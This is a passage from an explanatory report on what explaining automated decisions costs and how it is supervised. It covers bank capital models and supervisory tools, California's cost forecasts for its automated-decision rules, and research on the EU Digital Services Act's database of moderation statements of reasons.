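The evidence therefore supports the claim that complex models can perform better, but does not show that a particular bank needs one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one and show how much it improves results under widely different conditions. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on the bank, since it has the data and would profit from the model. Supervisors would still have to decide how large a gain is "significant". A rise from 82% to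 83% might be statistically clear in a sample of 650,000 people but still too small to justify giving up a readable model.

### Stricter treatment for capital

Banks must fund part of their business with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. Some use their own models to calculate how much they need. A bank usually prefers a lower figure, so it has a reason to choose a model that underestimates risk. The underestimate is harder to detect if nobody understands the model. When the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, first allowed such models, it warned that a black box the bank's own staff did not understand well would not inspire confidence.

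The rules can also conflict with accuracy. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, citing Dutch regulators, describe a requirement that estimates be "plausible and intuitive". A complex model may produce an estimate that looks odd to experienced staff but is more accurate.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a compromise between banning complex models for calculating capital requirements and allowing them freely. Supervisors could permit them only for certain types of risk and loan, or apply a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its required capital. Basel III, the current international agreement, sets the floor at 72.5% of the figure from standard formulas. If the formulas give €100 million and a bank's model gives €60 million, the bank would need €72.5 million. A floor of 85% for complex models would raise that to €85 million.

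A capital floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody knows what is wrong with it, but refused borrowers have no equivalent protection. Complex models might therefore be easier to control in capital calculations than in lending decisions, although Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call the capital case "trickier".

### Supervisors' staff and tools

Supervisors need staff who can judge what banks send them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say training these staff is "no trivial task", but do not estimate the cost. Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* reports that supervisors are not expected to build advanced models, but need enough technical knowledge to challenge firms that do. For the XGBoost model, an examiner should at least be able to ask which comparison case the bank used for its SHAP values, recalculate them with another, and see whether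 the reasons change.

If an authority supervised 40 banks with five high-risk models each, and spent three weeks a year on each model, it would need 600 weeks of specialist work a year, or about 13 full-time staff. Banks and AI companies also want people with these skills, and probably pay them more.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that American regulators began asking about AI in routine examinations this year. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has given them a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Shared questions should help smaller agencies, though their staff still have to judge the answers.

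Supervisors also have more urgent concerns than explainability. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from serious disruption.

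A shared tool might reduce the need for specialists. The BIS's *Project Noor* (2025) aims to build a prototype that supervisors can use to examine banks' models for themselves. They could check how sensitive a decision is to each factor and whether similar customers get similar treatment. The BIS's innovation centre in Hong Kong leads the project with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The BIS also lists the Saudi Central Bank as a partner.

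If supervisors ran the same tool with the same settings at every bank, they could compare results more easily than when each bank chooses its own method. The tool would still have the known flaws of attribution methods, so its results could be wrong in the same way at every bank. Project Noor is not intended to set standards, and banks would remain responsible for explaining their models. The partners planned to consult the banking industry over 12 months, but the BIS still lists the project as ongoing and has posted no results on the project page.

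## What explanations to affected people cost

An examiner may look at a bank's model once a year, but the bank may have to explain thousands of decisions to customers. Evidence about the cost of these explanations comes from California and the EU. In 2024 California published a cost forecast for its rules on automated decisions. In the EU, online platforms already send users billions of explanations a year under a different law, and researchers can examine copies.

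### California's forecast

The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces the state's main consumer privacy law. In 2024 it proposed rules for businesses that use automated systems to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan or a job. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated the cost of four duties in the draft:

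- **Notice:** Before using a system, the business tells people why it plans to use it and how it works.
- **Opt-out:** The business offers at least two ways to refuse automated processing, and stops within 15 days if someone uses one.
- **Access:** If someone asks, the business explains how it used the system in their case. After a decision that goes against someone, it has 15 days to tell them that they can ask.
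- **Testing:** A business that uses physical or biological traits, such as faces, to identify or profile people checks that the technology works and does not discriminate.

The economists counted only the work that the new rules would add to existing law. For example, businesses already had to let people opt out of the sale of their data, so the estimate includes the time needed to extend the opt-out system to automated decisions but not the time spent building it.

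They assumed that the extra work would take four to six hours a day for about a quarter of a year (60 working days), or 240 to 360 hours in total. At $91.14 an hour, the wage of a software developer in California, each business would spend $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year, with a midpoint of $27,342.

The privacy law covers an estimated 52,326 businesses, but the economists had no data on how many of them used automated systems in ways the rules would cover. They therefore calculated the cost for three scenarios and took the average:

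| Share of covered businesses | Number of businesses | First-year cost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $358 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $715 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $1,431 million |
| Average | 30,524 | $835 million |

They estimate that each later year would cost 15% to 30% as much as the first, or $125 million to $250 million, with higher costs in the earlier years.

### Weaknesses in the estimate

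The arithmetic is correct, but both of its main inputs are guesses. The economists based the hours on their own understanding of the draft rules and compared the result with experts' estimates for cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, two other parts of the same package. They applied the same hours to every business, regardless of how many automated systems it had or how many decisions it made each year.

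The number of businesses is even less certain. Averaging the three scenarios amounts to assuming that 58% of covered businesses used such systems. The estimated cost varies about sixfold, from $286 million with the fewest hours and businesses to $1.7 billion with the most of both.

Other choices in the calculation could make the estimate too high or too low. It uses developers' wages, which are higher than those of most people who would write notices or answer letters. For risk assessments, Behnke and colleagues used an average wage of $56.40 across clerks, compliance officers and lawyers. Using that wage here would have cut the $835 million to about $516 million. They also expected businesses subject to Colorado's AI law to have done some of the work already, but could not count those businesses. On the other hand, the calculation includes only wages, leaving out software licences, outside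 legal advice and other staff costs.

The figure also covers all four duties together, so the cost of explanations can't be separated out. The economists expected access to cost less than opt-outs or testing because they thought it would mainly require updating notification systems. This is reasonable for a business that uses a scorecard, but one that uses a neural network would also have to choose an explanation tool and a comparison case, and check the results, before it had an explanation to put in the notification. The same assessment does include a separate estimate for adding a link to a mobile app, at half an hour per business and $666,467 statewide.

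The later costs do not depend on how many people ask for an explanation either. The economists expected those costs to arise as more businesses adopted automated systems and existing users added new ones. Their estimate includes no forecast of the number of requests and no figure for how long one takes to answer, so nobody can use it to work out the cost of a single explanation.

### Narrower rules and a smaller estimate

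The agency's board adopted the final rules on 24 July 2025, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists many changes from the draft, most of which made the rules narrower:

- The rules apply only if a business makes a decision without human involvement. A decision is exempt if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.
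- They cover decisions about financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare, but no longer those about insurance or criminal justice.
- The duties of notice, opt-out and access no longer apply to profiling for advertising or to training AI systems.
- The agency dropped the testing duty and the notice that people would have received after a decision against them.
- Businesses may leave trade secrets out of their explanations.

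The business must still give anyone who asks for an explanation enough information about the system's logic to understand how the system processed their data to produce an output about them. It must also explain how it used that output in the decision. This is close to what the EU's Court of Justice requires, but a Californian in CK's position would have to know that she could ask, and the only notice the rules guarantee her comes before the decision.

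The agency now estimates that the rules on automated decisions will cost $447.7 million over ten years, because it expects them to apply to only 10% of covered businesses, or 5,233. That share is well below the lowest of the three original scenarios and is based on the agency's "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use such systems.

Nearly all of the reduction seems to come from the lower number of businesses that have to comply. The cost for each of them has hardly changed. It is about $86,000 over ten years under the new total, while the original figures imply $64,000 to $101,000, or $2.0 billion to $3.1 billion in total. If 25% of businesses had to comply instead of 10%, the new total would rise to about $1.1 billion.

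The estimate therefore depends most on the number of businesses covered, which is disputed. One comment published by the California Privacy Protection Agency argues that the definition could include nearly all automated processes, even hiring platforms and inventory systems. The exemption for human involvement could lower the number, because a business whose staff already approve each decision could avoid the rules by training them and giving them real authority. The agency's estimate would not count the cost of doing so.

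CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, called the economic analysis "paper-thin" and complained that even this analysis forecast tens of thousands of job losses. Kristian Stout of ICLE, a law and economics think tank, described compliance costs as substantial for businesses of all sizes, particularly those of the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. These complaints about the quality of the evidence are fair, but they are weak evidence of what explanations cost. The forecast job losses come from the whole package, which the agency expects to cost $4.8 billion over ten years. Cybersecurity audits account for 71% of that and the rules on automated decisions for 9%.

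The California Privacy Protection Agency forecasts benefits of $282 billion over ten years, about 58 times the cost, but all of them come from preventing cybercrime through audits and risk assessments. In its *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary*, the agency acknowledges that it could not find information to reliably quantify the benefits to consumers. Its case for explanations is that people need to know how a system used their data before they can decide whether to exercise other rights, such as correcting a mistake. That argument is good, but it doesn't establish whether the benefit is larger than $447.7 million.

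### Billions of explanations under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host other people's content to explain any decision to remove or restrict it. The explanation, called a statement of reasons in Article 17, goes to the user who posted the content. It must cover the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or company rule that the content broke, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. Online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, must also send a copy to a public database.

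In September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. A few marketplaces file most statements, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, a website that regroups the Commission's data. Many of the decisions are therefore about product listings rather than what people say online.

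The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out what a platform must enter for each decision:

- at least one restriction, such as removing content, stopping payments or suspending an account;
- the ground for the decision, which is either that the content was illegal or that it broke the platform's terms;
- the particular law or term, and up to 2,000 characters on why the content broke it;
- up to 5,000 characters on the facts and circumstances;
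- the type of content, and one of 16 categories, such as scams or violence.

The form has enough room for a real explanation, but a platform that makes a million decisions a day cannot have someone write 7,000 characters about each one, so it uses software to fill in the form. The Commission encourages platforms to send statements in batches of up to 100. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) call this "automated transparency".

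### How templates save money and what they lose

Suppose that Jonas, an invented seller, lists a kitchen knife on a marketplace, and an automated filter removes the listing. The marketplace might send him this statement:

> Our automated systems found that your listing breaches our policy on prohibited weapons. We have removed it in all EU countries. You can appeal within six months.

Someone at the marketplace has to write this text once, and perhaps have a lawyer check it and a translator put it into other languages. After that, a program can send it to a million sellers for almost nothing.

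Jonas learns which policy the marketplace applied, but not whether the filter reacted to his photograph, the word "blade" in his title or the length of the knife. So he can't tell whether to change the title, correct the measurements or stop selling the knife. The statement is closer to disclosure about a policy than to an explanation of his case.

Templates don't have to be so vague. The marketplace could write 20 sentences, one for each likely cause, and have its program select the right one. American lenders do something similar when they choose reasons from a standard list for an adverse action notice. Finding out which sentence is true is the expensive part. If the filter searches for banned words, the program can record the word it found at no extra cost. If the filter is a neural network, the marketplace has to pay to compute an attribution and to test whether the attributions are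 reliable enough for choosing between the sentences.

The public copies of the statements leave out more information. According to the European Commission, platforms have to remove personal data, and the database includes neither the user's options for appeal nor the content. An outsider could read that a marketplace removed Jonas's listing as a weapon, but could not see the knife. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which checks the format against ten questions about what a record of a decision should preserve, finds it strong on who decided, what material was involved and which rule applied, all of which a template can supply. The study did not examine the statements as users received them, so it doesn't show how much more users learned.

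The fixed categories also lose information. The most common violation in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", from which readers learn very little. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the categories with platforms' own rules and found that the two seem to cover partly different subjects. Some categories also overlap, so a platform may have several plausible choices for one decision. The study concludes that poor design, and not just unwillingness by platforms, may explain part of the vague reporting, but it cannot determine how much. If so, the Commission could make the statements more informative by improving the list, with little extra work for platforms on each decision.

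### What researchers found in the database

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared 630 million statements from eight large social networks, covering the second half of 2025, with the summary reports that the companies must publish for the same period. The table shows how many times some of the platforms acted on their own initiative against content that broke their terms. The two figures for each platform should match.

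| Platform | In the database | In the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Facebook's figures are fairly close, but X reported nearly 21 million actions for which it filed no statements. Because both figures come from the company, comparing them can show that at least one is wrong, but not which. X's users may still have received explanations, since informing the user and filing the public copy are separate duties.

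The figures for automation are no more reliable. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. X reported making nearly all of its decisions manually and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. The database's overall figure of 43% therefore depends on how each platform chose to fill in the form, and the true share could be considerably higher.

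Some statements also arrived late. The law requires platforms to file them "without undue delay", but the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually filed on the day of the decision, so the system does not seem to make such delays unavoidable.

Trujillo and colleagues then scored each platform from 1 to 5. X scored 1, the lowest possible, for its statements, but 4.67 for its summary report, as high as any platform. The researchers suspect that separate teams handle the two tasks. The scores involve judgement, particularly about how to weight missing data against late data, but different weights would not have changed X's score for its statements, because it came last on every measure of them.

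Researchers have still learned things from the database that they could not have learned from individual statements. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million statements from late 2023 and early 2024 and found that platforms applied 99% of their decisions across the whole EU and its associated countries. Automated decisions tended to be faster, and manual ones were more often limited to particular countries. But platforms did not have to report the language of the content, so the researchers could not check whether automated systems treated smaller languages worse.

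Other researchers are more critical. The Act gives the database three purposes: transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions and monitoring the spread of illegal content. *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) assesses it against all three and concludes that it falls short. In any case, a database of copies is better suited to studying patterns than to finding out whether someone like Jonas understood the message he received.

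### Fixed costs and the cost of each explanation

A company has to pay some costs before it sends its first explanation. It has to choose a method, test it, write the templates and build a way to receive requests. Other costs, such as computing and staff time, arise each time. If F is the fixed cost, n the number of explanations and c the cost of producing each one, then

average cost per explanation = F ÷ n + c

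California's estimate is nearly all fixed cost (F), while the EU's system works because platforms have kept the cost per explanation (c) close to zero. The table uses the Californian midpoint of $27,342 for F and compares a template that needs no staff time with a reply that takes a compliance officer half an hour, which costs $21.34 at the Californian assessment's wage of $42.67 an hour.

| Explanations | Average cost with a template | Average cost with half an hour of staff time |
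|---|---|---|
| 100 | $273 | $295 |
| 10,000 | $2.73 | $24.07 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.03 | $21.36 |

These figures are only illustrative, because the $27,342 also covers notices and opt-outs, and the half-hour is assumed, not measured. California's estimate for automated decisions includes no measured time for answering a request, and the EU's form has no field for what a statement cost the platform.

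The table shows why volume matters so much. For a small lender that explains 100 decisions, preparation accounts for most of the cost, so having someone check each letter adds only 8%. For a platform that explains millions, staff time is nearly the whole cost. Spending one minute on each of the 3.8 billion statements in the EU's database would take 63 million hours, or about 70,000 full-time staff working for six months. More thorough methods cost more at any volume. Tracing one decision inside a language model takes about 12 hours, which would cost about $1,100 at a developer's wage.

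California's decision to drop the notice after a refusal will probably lead fewer people to ask for explanations, which reduces the total cost of answering them. But the business still has to prepare, so each explanation will cost more on average because the fixed cost is spread over fewer of them.

A company could also send everyone a template that gives the main reason, and have staff investigate only when someone disputes it. Jonas's marketplace could afford to spend half an hour of staff time on each of 10,000 appeals, which would cost about $213,000, but not on each of a million removals, which would cost about $21 million. This approach works only if the first message is specific enough for people to recognise a mistake. Otherwise, people with good grounds for an appeal may never make one.

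### Who bears the cost

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that the whole package of regulations will cost a typical business $6,058 to $65,312 initially and $20,431 a year after that. A fixed cost is a heavier burden for a small company, which has fewer customers to spread it over. Businesses may pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices, but the agency lists the amount as "unknown". The state expects to pay only about $129,000 a year to handle complaints and filings.

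Neither the Californian estimate nor the EU's database includes the time of the people who receive explanations. The company saves money by using a template that names only the policy Jonas broke, but he then has to work out the rest himself, appeal, or give up the sale.

Some of the work also falls to the people who settle disputes. The Digital Services Act lets users take a platform's decision to an independent body instead of a court. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving large platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. People are more likely to challenge decisions they think are wrong, so this is not the error rate for all decisions. The figure also doesn't show that better statements would have prevented the disputes. But in each case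 someone had to examine the content and the rule individually, which the template had allowed the platform to skip.
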